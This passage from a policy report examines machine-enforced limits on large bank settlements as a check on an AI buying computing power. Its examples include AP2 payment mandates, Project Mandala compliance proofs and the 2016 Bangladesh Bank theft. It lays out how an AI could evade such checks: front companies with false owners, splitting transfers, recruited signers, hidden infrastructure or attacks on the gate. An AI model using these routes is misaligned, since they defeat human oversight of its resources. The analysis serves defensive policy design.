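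Each bank had all the data about its own customers. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, plus codes for the sender and receiver. Both used machine-learning models to flag the riskiest 1% of accounts. The banks found 44% of the illicit accounts on their own and the operator found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The gain was larger for types of schemes that were not in the training data, where the banks' detection rate rose from 33% to 41%.

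So the two kinds of information complement each other, which is an argument for checks in both places. But the gains would probably be smaller against an AI buying servers. Hertha simulated consumers but no company accounts, and left large-value systems such as Fedwire for later work. The operator's data helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at many banks, whereas a front company could pay for $50 million of servers from a single account.

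The models also needed confirmed past cases to learn from. When the team tried methods that flag unusual patterns without learning from such cases, the operator's detection rate dropped from 39% to 6%. Nobody has a large set of confirmed cases in which an AI bought computing power through a front company. A gate would have to use models trained on other kinds of crime, and an AI's purchases may not look like money laundering.

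### What the seller could contribute

A cloud provider knows how many GPUs a customer is renting and can cut the customer off mid-month, even if the customer is buying on credit. But the provider has a commercial reason to keep serving a paying customer, and it can't see what that customer rents elsewhere.

Sellers could also supply evidence for a check made elsewhere, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that, according to Google, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and American Express.

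*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current AP2 specification, requires the seller to sign a description of the purchase. The agent then presents two signed records, called mandates. One shows the seller that the agent may buy those goods, and the other shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. The payment mandate contains a hash of the seller's description, a short code that would change if anybody altered the description. This lets the payment companies tie the money to one purchase.

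A gate on Fedwire could require a similar code with every large transfer. A buyer could then tell its bank it was buying office furniture and spend the money on chips only if the seller helped it lie. The buyer might get around this by setting up a second front company as the seller, but that company would still need to get the chips from somewhere.

### The rule in words and symbols

Suppose a government settles on the following rule. A transfer below the threshold settles as it does now. A larger transfer settles only if an identified person has signed it, a bank or registry has attested who the beneficial owner is, that owner's transfers over seven days come to no more than a cap, and a hold has passed. In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

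Settle(p, t) ⇔ (x < T) ∨ [Signed(h, p) ∧ Attested(b, p) ∧ (S(b, t) + x ≤ C) ∧ (t − t₀ ≥ d)]

Here:

- p is the transfer, x is its size, t₀ is when the bank submitted it and t is the time now.
- T is the threshold, C is the cap and d is the length of the hold in days.
- h is the person who signed and b is the beneficial owner.
- S(b, t) is the sum of b's other gated transfers that settled in the seven days before t.

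With a threshold of $1 million, a cap of $20 million and a hold of two days, the $50 million server purchase can never settle as one transfer because it exceeds the cap. The buyer can split it into transfers of $20 million, $20 million and $10 million and submit them all today. They settle on days 2, 9 and 16. The hold accounts for two of the 16 days and the cap for the other 14.

A computer can completely verify some parts of this rule. The other parts depend on attestations. The computer can verify the signature on an attestation, but it has to take somebody's word that the attested fact is true.

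| Part of the rule | What a machine can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The amount in the order | Nothing |
| Signature | A particular key signed this exact order | The key belongs to this person, who made the decision |
| Beneficial owner | A bank or registry signed the statement | The statement is true |
| Seven-day total | The sum is correct and within the cap | Every transfer names the right owner |
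| Hold | d days have passed | Nothing |

A government could add a clause about purpose, such as "these servers will not train an AI above a certain size". That clause would also be an attestation, but it would concern the servers' future use.

The machine can do every check available to it correctly and still get the wrong seven-day total, because the total depends on ownership labels that may be wrong. Suppose the buyer has three front companies, each with a different person posing as its owner, and each company orders a third of the servers. All three transfers are under the cap, so the whole purchase clears on day 2 without the fourteen-day delay.

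The threshold leaves another gap, because the buyer can still split the purchase into payments of under $1 million. To close it, the rule would have to count small transfers towards the total, and every transfer on Fedwire would then need an attested owner.

Timing can also defeat the check. If an owner sends $20 million through each of two banks at the same moment, and both banks check the total before either transfer settles, both transfers can pass even if together they exceed the cap. To prevent this, someone has to keep a single running total and reserve part of the cap as soon as an order arrives. The settlement operator is the natural choice, but a cap covering both Fedwire and CHIPS would require the two operators to share the record.

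### Project Mandala's compliance proofs

In Project Mandala, BIS and the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore have already built a prototype that attaches proofs of compliance checks to large cross-border payments. According to BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024), the sending bank enters the two countries, the type of transaction and the amount. The software then finds the rules that apply, runs the checks and produces the proofs. The receiving bank can verify the proofs instead of repeating the checks.

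Mandala uses zero-knowledge proofs to check clients against public sanctions lists. These proofs show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its input data. The sending bank's software compares the bank's client with the list and produces a proof that it did so. The proof includes a hash of the list, so the receiving bank can tell whether the sender used the current version. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, but verifying it is almost instant, which suits a system that settles hundreds of payments a minute. The proof doesn't establish that the client's details were correct.

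Mandala also tested something close to the seven-day total. Malaysian companies need the central bank's approval to borrow more than a total of 100 million ringgit (about $23 million when the report came out) in foreign currency from unrelated foreign lenders. At present, a Malaysian bank usually asks the borrower to declare how much it already owes. In the prototype, the bank's computer and the central bank's computer jointly calculate whether a new loan would break the limit, without revealing their figures to each other. Because the check uses the central bank's single set of records instead of the borrower's declaration, the borrower can't hide a loan by taking it through another bank.

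When the two institutions finish that check, they sign a message to confirm it. BIS counts this message as a proof, but in this report's terms it is an attestation, and a far better one than a form the borrower filled in.

The project's second test involved South Korean rules on foreign investments, which have the same gap as the threshold above. A company must report to the central bank once its purchases of securities pass $100,000 in a calendar year, but only purchases above $5,000 count towards that total.

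Mandala's designers connected the proofs to payments in two ways. In the first, they created two test banks in a simulator run by Swift. The payment order carried an identification number in an existing field, and the receiving bank used that number to look up the proofs before approving the payment. Swift's network delivered the order whether or not the proofs were valid, so only the receiving bank checked them. Swift is exploring whether the network itself could validate the proofs.

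The second test was fully proof-gated. It used an experimental digital currency, of the kind a central bank might issue to banks, on a test blockchain. The sending bank locked its tokens in a program that would transfer them only if every proof was valid. The transfer didn't need approval from bank employees, and they couldn't push it through if a proof failed.

So the system works, at least in a laboratory. BIS doesn't report how much time or money it saved. The project didn't cover connecting the system to a real-time gross settlement system, verifying identities or establishing beneficial owners, and a gate would rely most on the last two. A second phase began in November 2025, with the central banks of India, Kuwait and the Philippines among the partners, and one of its aims is to measure the benefits, according to BIS's *Project Mandala*.

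### Why a payment message can't show that no AI was in charge

A payment message can't prove that no AI directed the transfer, and better cryptography wouldn't change that. A gate therefore can't use the message to enforce the most direct rule, which would be to settle a large transfer only with such proof.

Suppose a finance director decides to buy $50 million of servers and signs the order. Now suppose an AI tells the same director to buy the same servers, and the director signs the same order. The bank receives identical messages in both cases, so a program that checks only the message has to accept both or reject both.

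More data would help only if the AI's involvement changed the data. A bank could require a fingerprint, a video call or a visit to a branch, and any of these would be good evidence that a living person approved the payment, but they wouldn't show whose idea it was. The bank could also make the director declare that no AI was in charge, but an accomplice would lie, and a director who took the job online and believed the employer was human would unknowingly sign a false declaration.

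It is also unclear what the declaration would mean. A treasurer might ask a language model to compare five quotes for servers and then accept its first choice. Another might let it choose the supplier, the quantity and the date, and read the order for ten seconds before signing. A law would have to define where direction by an AI begins, and there is no obvious threshold.

Proving that an AI did take part is much easier, provided the AI cooperates. Nishant Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, which sets industry standards for logging in, points out that today's payment infrastructure is designed for a human to be present at checkout and provides little verifiable evidence of what the user intended. AP2 is meant to supply that evidence. A user who won't be present signs a mandate in advance that sets limits for the agent. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits, including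 a price range, a set of permitted sellers and a total budget. The agent signs each purchase with its own key, and the seller and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits. AP2 requires them to do this with ordinary deterministic code, because a language model might be manipulated into accepting a bad purchase.

These mandates are probably the best existing model for the signature part of a gate. They would record which agent spent what, and on whose authority. But the user sets the limits, so a company that wants its AI to spend $500 million can sign for $500 million. An AI trying to hide would also have no reason to use an agent's key if it could get a person's. Some of the rules also depend on the agent following them. For example, to prevent several purchases on one authorisation, the specification forbids an agent to present another advance mandate unless the previous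 attempt failed. A dishonest agent could try anyway, and someone else would have to keep a record to catch it.

Requiring a person's signature would still do some good, because an AI without a lawful owner would have to steal a key or recruit someone to sign, and a recruit might get suspicious or go to the police. If the signer had to appear in person, the number of signers would also limit how many large payments the AI could make in a day.

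### Dickson's critique of formal verification

The difficulty with attestations is part of a wider dispute about whether mathematical proofs can make AI safe. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticises the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues that inspired the idea of a gate. He mainly argues that a proof applies to symbols and rules, while the harm people worry about happens in the physical world. For example, engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, which ruled out certain bugs but didn't guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

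The rest of Dickson's argument is about what it would take to extend a proof to the world. It would require an accurate model of everything relevant, which for the most serious threats includes human bodies, minds and societies. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, which Dickson describes as near the limit of the science. The model would also need detailed data about the starting conditions, and he notes that getting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. He accepts that AI will probably get better at finding proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the modelling and measurement problems. A proof about a machine is also useful only if the actual machine matches the one the proof describes, and confirming that could take constant physical inspection.

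Some of this applies less to a settlement system, where a proof about the entries in the computer is a proof about the money. The inspection problem is also less serious, because banks already rely on the Federal Reserve's computers to keep their balances correctly and would rely on the same institution to run the check.

The problem of starting data applies fully to a gate, whose starting data are the names of the people who control each company. A proof built on a false name is worthless however carefully the machine checks it. The modelling problem also returns when the rule mentions danger. A gate can check "No attested owner may send more than $20 million in seven days" against the ledger, but nobody knows how to write "No AI may gather enough resources to be dangerous" as a formula, since that rule is about the world outside the ledger.

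Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum. He agreed with most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He aims to protect infrastructure, for instance by proving that a particular class of attacker can't extract a cryptographic key.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post made the related complaint that Dickson had attacked the idea of proving any DNA sequence harmless, when the proposals included much narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens.

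Another commenter on the LessWrong copy, who likes verified software, gave what may be the most useful test of which goals are narrow enough. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but it can't realistically carry a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some server elsewhere on the internet, because whoever wrote the proof would have to know everything about every such server. The cap and the hold pass this test because they concern what the settlement system itself does, so engineers could plausibly prove that its software never breaks them. They couldn't realistically prove that a buyer will never use the servers to do harm later.

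The narrow proofs would be worth having because a gate would be an attractive target, and an AI good at finding software flaws might find it easier to break the gate than to recruit a director. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly favours building more verified software in general but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

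Under this rule, the hold and the cap's arithmetic would work equally well whether the buyer was a person, a company or an AI, because neither depends on knowing which. The cap would still depend on the owner's name, though. A gate could therefore delay large transfers fairly reliably, but would be much worse at identifying the ones an AI had ordered.

In the same LessWrong exchange, one participant said that an AI could avoid the protected systems altogether by building its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and said that his designs for a safe end state require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Payments have no such infrastructure, so even a gate with perfect software would govern only the transfers that people or AIs chose to send through it.

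## The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves tried to move $951 million out of the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They couldn't bypass the payment system, because the money existed only as a balance at the New York Fed. The case therefore tests the third premise fairly directly, that a gate can pick out the right transfers or delay them.

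### From the first order to the last payment

The New York Fed is Bangladesh Bank's correspondent. According to The Daily Star, Bangladesh Bank sends it orders by SWIFT, and it carries them out over Fedwire. Intruders had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers and obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials. They waited until the evening of Thursday 4 February, when most staff had gone home and Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend was about to start.

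The first order, for $20 million to an account in Sri Lanka, reached New York just after 9:55 a.m. Another 34 followed over the next four hours, according to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. All 35 lacked the name of the correspondent bank that should receive the money next, so the New York Fed rejected them. The thieves filled in the missing details and sent the orders again. This time the New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million, but not the other 30, worth about $850 million.

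Bangladesh Bank gave a slightly different count when it sued Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received most of the money. According to the judge's summary of the complaint (Masley, 2022, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*), there were 36 orders. The New York Fed paid the Sri Lankan one at the first attempt, rejected the rest, and received 34 of them again between 12:30 and 2 p.m. New York time. Both versions end with the same five payments. Masley assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether the case could proceed, so they remain one side's account.

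According to the complaint, the thieves corrected their faulty orders in response to the New York Fed's messages about them. Any payment system that gives reasons for rejecting an order would help an intruder in the same way, and an AI could correct the order in seconds.

The four Philippine payments were for about $6 million, $20 million, $25 million and $30 million. The New York Fed sent them over Fedwire to RCBC's accounts at Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and Citibank, so a gate on Fedwire could have stopped each of them.

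### Why the New York Fed stopped thirty orders

One of at least four explanations is that details about the recipients were missing. It comes from an internal Bangladesh Bank document from March 2016, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*.

A misspelling by the thieves explains the recovery of $20 million better than it explains the 30 unpaid orders. *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* (Spicer and Finkle, 2016) cited banking sources who said that a thief's typing error, along with an unusual number of payments to private recipients, had alerted the New York Fed. The other accounts place the error in the Sri Lankan order, which the New York Fed had already paid. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name, and a Sri Lankan bank noticed and returned the money.

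*The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reported that the New York Fed said it had stopped the orders for a sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. In a letter to Carolyn Maloney, a member of the House committee that oversees the Federal Reserve, New York Fed general counsel Thomas Baxter wrote that after the five payments had gone out, staff flagged "several" other orders to check them against US sanctions. They found these orders "potentially suspicious" during that manual review.

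Das and Spicer attribute the sanctions flag to the word "Jupiter" in the address. The thieves were sending the money to an RCBC branch on Jupiter Street in Metro Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Neither had any connection with the theft. A person familiar with the New York Fed's handling of the case told them it was a "total fluke" that the bank hadn't paid the full $951 million.

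Baxter's letter is compatible with the Reuters investigation, and it is good evidence that the New York Fed paid five orders before it checked for sanctions, and suspected fraud only after that. Baxter was defending the New York Fed, which Bangladesh Bank was considering suing, but his account is more believable because it does not make the New York Fed look good. The Reuters claim about Jupiter depends on unnamed sources in the United States and Bangladesh, though the reporters also reviewed payment messages and internal documents.

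The word "Jupiter" can't be the whole explanation either. Das and Spicer report that it also appeared in the four Philippine orders the New York Fed paid. A source told Bentley that some of the false names on those four orders were on blocked orders too. And the sources date the Jupiter alarm to Friday, when the 30 orders had already gone unpaid for a day. On Thursday evening the New York Fed had asked Dhaka about only 12 of them, mentioning individual recipients and inconsistent details.

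Most likely, sanctions screening held up the orders and luck played a large part. Nobody has publicly explained why five of the 35 got through. Maloney, relying on press reports, asked why the New York Fed had requested reconfirmation of all 35 orders and then paid five without waiting for an answer. In Das and Spicer's timeline, however, the Fed didn't ask about the paid orders until Friday, the day after it had paid them.

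### How the New York Fed reviewed orders in 2016

A New York Fed unit called Central Bank and International Account Services ran the accounts of foreign central banks, and about ten of its staff processed payment requests. Spicer and Finkle put the volume at around 2,000 transactions and $80 billion a day, most of which the bank approved automatically after computer screening. Das and Spicer give $800 billion a day for the New York Fed, possibly because they count more kinds of payment. Even at the lower figure, the thieves' orders were about 1.2% of a day's business.

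The checks covered format, authentication, sanctions and money laundering. One official told Spicer and Finkle that the automated scanners would not protect the bank against fraudulent transfers. Card companies can spot unusual spending as it happens, but the New York Fed usually looked for unusual payments the following day.

A short program that compared new payment orders with the account's past ones could have flagged the thieves' orders by either their number or their recipients. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders, fewer than two per working day, and none had been to an individual. On 4 February the New York Fed received 35 in about four hours, mostly for individuals. The program would sometimes have flagged legitimate payments too, but the account sent so few orders that staff could probably have managed the occasional phone call.

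Before the theft, some officials at the New York Fed worried that thieves might take over the computers of a poorly protected central bank and send payment orders over SWIFT. They thought this was unlikely but potentially disastrous, and focused more on money laundering, sanctions and the security of Fedwire. The New York Fed also had no power to audit its customers' security.

Communication between the banks was just as weak. The New York Fed sent its questions to Bangladesh Bank by SWIFT, but the thieves had sabotaged Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system. An official who came in on Friday found that the messages hadn't printed, assumed the printer was faulty and went home. When his colleagues discovered the theft on Saturday, they emailed, faxed and tried to phone the New York Fed using contact details from its website, but staff there monitored those channels only on weekdays.

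The table combines Das and Spicer's timeline with the resubmission times in the complaint.

| New York | Dhaka | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9:55 a.m. | Thursday, 8:55 p.m. | The first order arrives |
| Thursday, 12:30–2 p.m. | Thursday, 11:30 p.m. to Friday, 1 a.m. | The thieves resend the orders |
| Thursday, nearly 5 p.m. | Friday, nearly 4 a.m. | The New York Fed asks about 12 orders |
| Friday | Friday night to Saturday morning | The New York Fed asks about four paid orders and all 30 unpaid ones |
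| Saturday, 1:30 a.m. | Saturday, 12:30 p.m. | Bangladesh Bank discovers the theft |
| Monday, about 1 a.m. | Monday, about noon | Bangladesh Bank gets a warning through on SWIFT |
| Monday, 7:30 a.m. | Monday, 6:30 p.m. | New York Fed staff arrive at work |

### Testing the rule against the theft

The rule in the previous section sets a $1 million threshold and a cap of $20 million in seven days. It requires a signature from an identified person, an attested beneficial owner and a two-day hold.

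All five payments were above $1 million, so the gate would have applied to them. With a $100 million threshold, it would not have applied to any of the five. The 35 orders averaged about $27 million.

The signature clause would not have helped, because the thieves had valid credentials. The New York Fed defended itself on this ground, saying that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders (Reuters, *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds*, 2016). A Bangladeshi government panel suspected that insiders had helped the thieves. If they did, even a stricter signature rule might have failed.

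The ownership clause would also have let the orders through, because the account did belong to Bangladesh Bank and the attestation would have been true. If the rule had also required an attestation about the recipient, RCBC would have had to vouch for accounts it had opened in May 2015, in false names, with $500 in each. A machine would still have accepted RCBC's signature even if, as Bangladesh Bank alleges, the account holders' driving licences were fake and four of RCBC's five welcome letters came back undelivered.

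The $20 million weekly cap would have blocked the $25 million and $30 million payments. If the Sri Lankan payment had settled first, it would have used up the week's allowance, and the thieves would have lost even that money when the Sri Lankan bank returned it. But foreign central bankers often order withdrawals of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Spicer and Finkle, so they couldn't work under such a low cap. A cap high enough for them could have let the entire $101 million through.

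A two-day hold on the resubmitted orders would have ended early on Saturday afternoon in New York. By then Bangladesh Bank had known about the theft for about half a day, but it couldn't reach anyone who could cancel the payments. However, the New York Fed's own staff had doubts by Friday, when they asked about the four Philippine payments. If the hold had kept those payments waiting, staff could presumably have stopped them as they stopped the other 30.

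A hold of two business days would have lasted until Monday afternoon, several hours after staff could read Bangladesh Bank's warning. It would probably have prevented the loss without requiring any proof about the sender, but somebody would still have needed to become suspicious and have the authority to act.

### Where the $81 million went

Fedwire payments are final, so once the four had settled, Bangladesh Bank needed other banks to cooperate. It sent stop requests on Monday 8 February. According to Bangladesh Bank, Wells Fargo replied that day, Bank of New York Mellon replied the next day that it couldn't find the transaction, and Citigroup didn't answer four messages.

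RCBC could also have stopped the money. Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC froze the accounts on Friday evening because the transactions looked suspicious, and that an executive had the freeze lifted after 45 minutes. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines for the Lunar New Year. RCBC received the stop requests at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday and forwarded them to the branch. Staff there then moved about $58 million out of the accounts, according to the transfers in the complaint, and did not enforce a freeze until 3:31 p.m., when $68,335.63 was left.

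If those allegations are true, the events at RCBC are better evidence for a machine-enforced rule than anything that happened in New York. RCBC had decided to freeze money it had identified as suspicious, and one of its own executives reversed the decision. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines to remove this kind of human weakness. A freeze that no single executive could lift might have saved more than two-thirds of the $81 million.

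A money-transfer company called Philrem converted most of the money into pesos. The complaint traces about $29 million to the operator of the Solaire casino and another $30.6 million to cash deliveries. Philrem also sent 1 billion pesos, which American Banker puts at $21.6 million, to the company that ran the Midas casino. These amounts add up to roughly the full $81 million. Gamblers turned the casino money into chips, played with them for several weeks, and could exchange what remained for cash. Philippine law at the time exempted casinos from reporting suspicious transactions.

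Less than a fifth of the $81 million has come back. The Philippine government recovered about $15 million from the owner of one casino, and $66.4 million is still missing, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, which cites Bangladeshi police, reports that about $14 million was recovered through various efforts and only $68,000 through RCBC. It also reports that a Dhaka court has ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC 1 billion pesos, about $21 million, in August 2016. A Philippine court convicted the manager of the RCBC branch of money laundering in 2019.

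Bangladesh Bank sued in New York, in federal court in 2019 and in state court in 2020. In April 2022 Masley dismissed the claims against the casino operators, according to FindLaw's *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation*. In January 2023 she refused to dismiss the case against RCBC. JD Supra describes that ruling as one of several New York decisions that assert jurisdiction over foreign banks even when their only tie to the state is a correspondent account.

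An appeal court dismissed three of the claims in February 2024 but let the rest proceed (Inquirer, *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist*, 2024). It also found that it had no jurisdiction over four RCBC employees (New York Appellate Digest). RCBC rejects the accusations and has sued Bangladesh Bank for defamation. The parties were still disputing documents and testimony in April 2026, when the court granted RCBC's request to seal some of the evidence (Masley, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

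The Bangladeshi investigation has moved even more slowly. Bangladesh Bank filed a police complaint in March 2016 without naming a suspect. On 25 November 2026 the police failed to submit their report, and the court postponed the deadline for the hundredth time, to 30 December.

Correspondent banking therefore gives American courts power over foreign banks, but the courts use it too slowly to stop anyone from spending stolen money. Ten years would give an AI, or anyone else, plenty of time to use whatever it had bought.

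### New safeguards, and how long they lasted

Investigators soon found that the theft was one of several. Bentley mentions at least three other cases, and Fortune (2016) reported that Swift was urging banks to strengthen their security after learning of multiple attacks. Swift maintained that nobody had breached its network and that customers were responsible for protecting their own systems. It then set up a customer security programme, with controls for banks to apply to the computers they use to send orders. In May 2016 it also promised tools to detect compromised accounts and flag payment orders that departed from a customer's normal pattern.

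The controls make it harder to steal credentials, while the pattern checks could catch a thief who already has them. The pattern checks therefore come closer to limiting the payments themselves. They would probably have caught 35 orders to unfamiliar recipients in one morning, but an intruder who studied the account's usual payments could imitate them.

The New York Fed also set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders. On 15 February 2016, it signed an agreement with Bangladesh Bank that required extra authentication. Under the new procedure, the New York Fed could pay an order from Dhaka only after phoning one of two or three named officials and matching the voice to a sample.

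By August the two banks had agreed to withdraw the extra measures, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). The sources said the New York Fed wanted to drop the measures because they delayed genuine payments. A senior official in Dhaka wanted more time to improve the bank's systems first.

This is a discouraging precedent for the fifth premise, that the burden on everyone else is bearable. The procedure covered a single account that normally sent fewer than two orders a day and had just lost $81 million. If the delay was still too much for the New York Fed after six months, banks seem unlikely to accept a similar delay on the roughly 89,000 Fedwire transfers above $1 million each day. An automatic hold would need fewer phone calls, though, and a legal requirement would be harder to drop than an agreement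 between two banks.

### How far the case applies to an AI

The theft supports the basic case for a gate. The New York Fed could have refused every order, and it protected 89% of the money by refusing 30 of them. Stopping the orders before settlement also worked far better than trying to recover the money afterwards.

But the New York Fed stopped the orders largely by accident. If RCBC's branch had been on another street, the thieves might have taken several hundred million dollars more. They also made avoidable mistakes. They left out required information, misspelled a recipient's name and sent far more orders than usual, mostly to individuals. An AI that had studied the account might have sent a few plausible orders to companies over several weeks. One failed theft doesn't show how often a gate would catch attackers like that.

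The theft most resembles the case of an AI without a lawful owner that takes over somebody else's account. The account holder, as the victim, has every reason to object once it notices the payments, and a hold gives it time to notice and object.

When an AI pays through a front company, there is no such victim. If the bank calls to check a $20 million order for servers, the company's director confirms it, and the hold expires without anybody objecting. There is also no victim when a company openly buys computing power for its own AI. Someone outside the transaction would have to stop either purchase, and the Bangladesh Bank case doesn't show whether anyone would.

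The thieves also needed untraceable cash, which is why they used false accounts and casinos. An AI buying computing power would instead need a working relationship with a supplier, who could cut it off later. That would give the authorities a chance to intervene after settlement, which they lacked in Manila. But an AI with its own funds could choose how to hold and move them, whereas the thieves had to get the money out of one account at one bank. North Korea, whose hackers US prosecutors blame for the theft, has since turned to stealing cryptocurrency.

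The preparation took much longer than the payments. Bangladesh Bank dates the first intrusion attempts to January 2015, 13 months before the theft, and RCBC opened the false accounts nine months before it. A two-day hold on the payments would have lengthened the plan by less than 1%, so it could have stopped the thieves only by giving someone time to catch them.

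## What happened to those cut off from banks and payment networks

The fourth premise is that other routes for the same value are slower, smaller or dearer than the one with the gate. Nobody has built such a gate, so the closest evidence comes from banks and merchants that lost a payment route altogether. Most of them tried substitution, which means moving the same value by another route when one closes or slows down. Four measures describe how well it works:

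- how much value the new route can carry in a given time
- how soon the payer can start using it
- how much extra it costs, including the risk of losing the money
- how much of it the authorities can see

A $20 million weekly cap and a two-day hold would spread the $50 million server purchase over 16 days. Suppose a foreign bank outside those limits could carry $50 million a week, but opening an account there takes 30 days. The first purchase through that bank would take 37 days, so the buyer would do better to accept the cap and hold. The second would take seven days, because the account would already be open. A slow start therefore delays only buyers who haven't planned ahead, while low capacity and high costs affect every purchase.

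### Iran's banks lose SWIFT twice

Iranian banks lost access to Swift in 2012 and again in 2018, both times after the United States put pressure on Swift. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) describes both cases. In February 2012, US legislation threatened sanctions against anyone who carried financial messages for listed Iranian banks. Swift is a Belgian cooperative bound by EU law, so it waited for the EU to act. On 15 March the EU banned it from serving some Iranian banks, including the central bank, and Swift disconnected them. They regained access in 2016 under the Iran nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and gave Swift six months to disconnect the banks again or face sanctions. Swift complied, although EU law did not require it to this time.

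The first disconnection, of Iranian banks, hurt sellers as well as buyers. *Western Sanctions on Iranian Banks Make Trade Harder* (Lipin, 2012) reported that Iranian customers owed hundreds of German exporters $4.7 billion for goods they had already received and could no longer pay for through their banks. The figure came from the head of the German-Iranian Chamber of Commerce, who had an interest in stressing the damage. Similarly, an AI that bought servers on credit would already have the servers if it was cut off before paying.

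New credit was harder to get. The International Chamber of Commerce described an Iranian steel mill that negotiated for weeks with a Chinese supplier. The supplier would not accept a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The mill would have had to find the money earlier or buy elsewhere. This is only one anecdote, but it shows a kind of difficulty that would not appear in payment statistics.

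In the long run, Iran still moved a lot of value. A press report quoted by the blog Law in Action put Iran's oil exports above 1.5 million barrels a day in 2024, which is about $105 million a day at an assumed price of $70 a barrel. According to Onramp's *September 1, 2026 Weekly Market Brief* (2026), China buys roughly 90% of the oil, and the US Treasury's sanctions office said in May 2026 that Iran settles its oil sales mainly in yuan. Onramp is a bitcoin business, so it has some interest in describing ways around banks, but Semafor's *Yuan's growing clout undermines Washington* (2026) also reported that Iran was using yuan, cryptocurrency and a Chinese alternative to SWIFT.

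Iran's substitution worked in terms of volume. How quickly it worked is harder to judge, because the sanctions relief of 2016 interrupts the record and the export figure comes more than five years after the second disconnection. The main drawback is probably that yuan are most useful for buying from China. The oil no longer appears in Chinese customs data, although the US Treasury clearly knows about the trade. Iran also took payment in gold and goods, which the next section covers.

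Designing a substitute payment route can be easier than persuading companies to use it. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a clearing house for trade with Iran. It netted what European importers owed Iran against what Iran owed European exporters, so it needed no SWIFT message. INSTEX completed its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020, but Cipriani and colleagues describe it as largely unused. Few companies wanted to use it, probably because they valued their business with the United States more than trade with Iran.

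### How German money took detours

Iran's case can't show what would have happened without the sanctions. *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows* (Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2016) comes closer to showing this, using records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Companies and banks in Germany have to report most cross-border financial transactions above €12,500. The paper compares flows between Germany and 20 countries before and after sanctions, using flows with other countries to account for general changes over time.

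Sanctions cut the flows by an average of about half over the whole period they were in force. The number of reported entries fell by about a quarter, and the average value of each entry by between 24% and 36%. In the quarterly estimates, the effect began to fade after two quarters, but the recovery was probably only partial because the average fall over the whole period was still so large.

The more useful test was whether firms had rerouted money through other countries. Besedeš and colleagues looked at German firms that had dealt with a country in the year before it came under sanctions. If only the EU had imposed the sanctions, these firms could try sending money through a country outside the EU, whereas most countries would in theory enforce United Nations sanctions.

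*You're banned! The effect of sanctions on German cross-border financial flows* (Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2017) reports that after EU-only sanctions, these firms' flows with the target's five largest trading partners rose by between 40% and almost 100% more than their flows with everywhere else. After UN sanctions, their flows with other countries fell. Firms that were only looking for new business should have reacted the same way to both, so evasion is the likelier explanation. The paper did not trace any individual payment to a sanctioned country, and its 2016 draft said only that EU sanctions were "possibly partly evaded", a qualification the published version drops.

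Banks shifted business in a similar way. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (2018) covers eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015. Banks in Germany reduced their positions in the target countries by 38%, but the average foreign branch or subsidiary of a German bank did not reduce its positions. Branches and subsidiaries in countries with low financial standards lent relatively more to the target countries, especially when only the EU had imposed the sanctions.

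Both results suggest that a gate in one country or bloc would push some payments to its neighbours. An American gate would cover roughly a quarter of the money passing through real-time gross settlement systems, so payers would have many other systems to use.

The German records leave out payments for imports and exports, which matter most to somebody buying servers. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, in *Smart or Smash?*, looked at trade separately and found that financial sanctions reduced trade in goods about half as much as they reduced financial flows. The whole effect on goods came from episodes in which governments had also restricted exports. Where governments restricted only finance, trade in goods seems to have continued. This is probably the strongest evidence here against the fourth premise, and it suggests that limiting chip exports would be more effective than limiting payments for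 chips.

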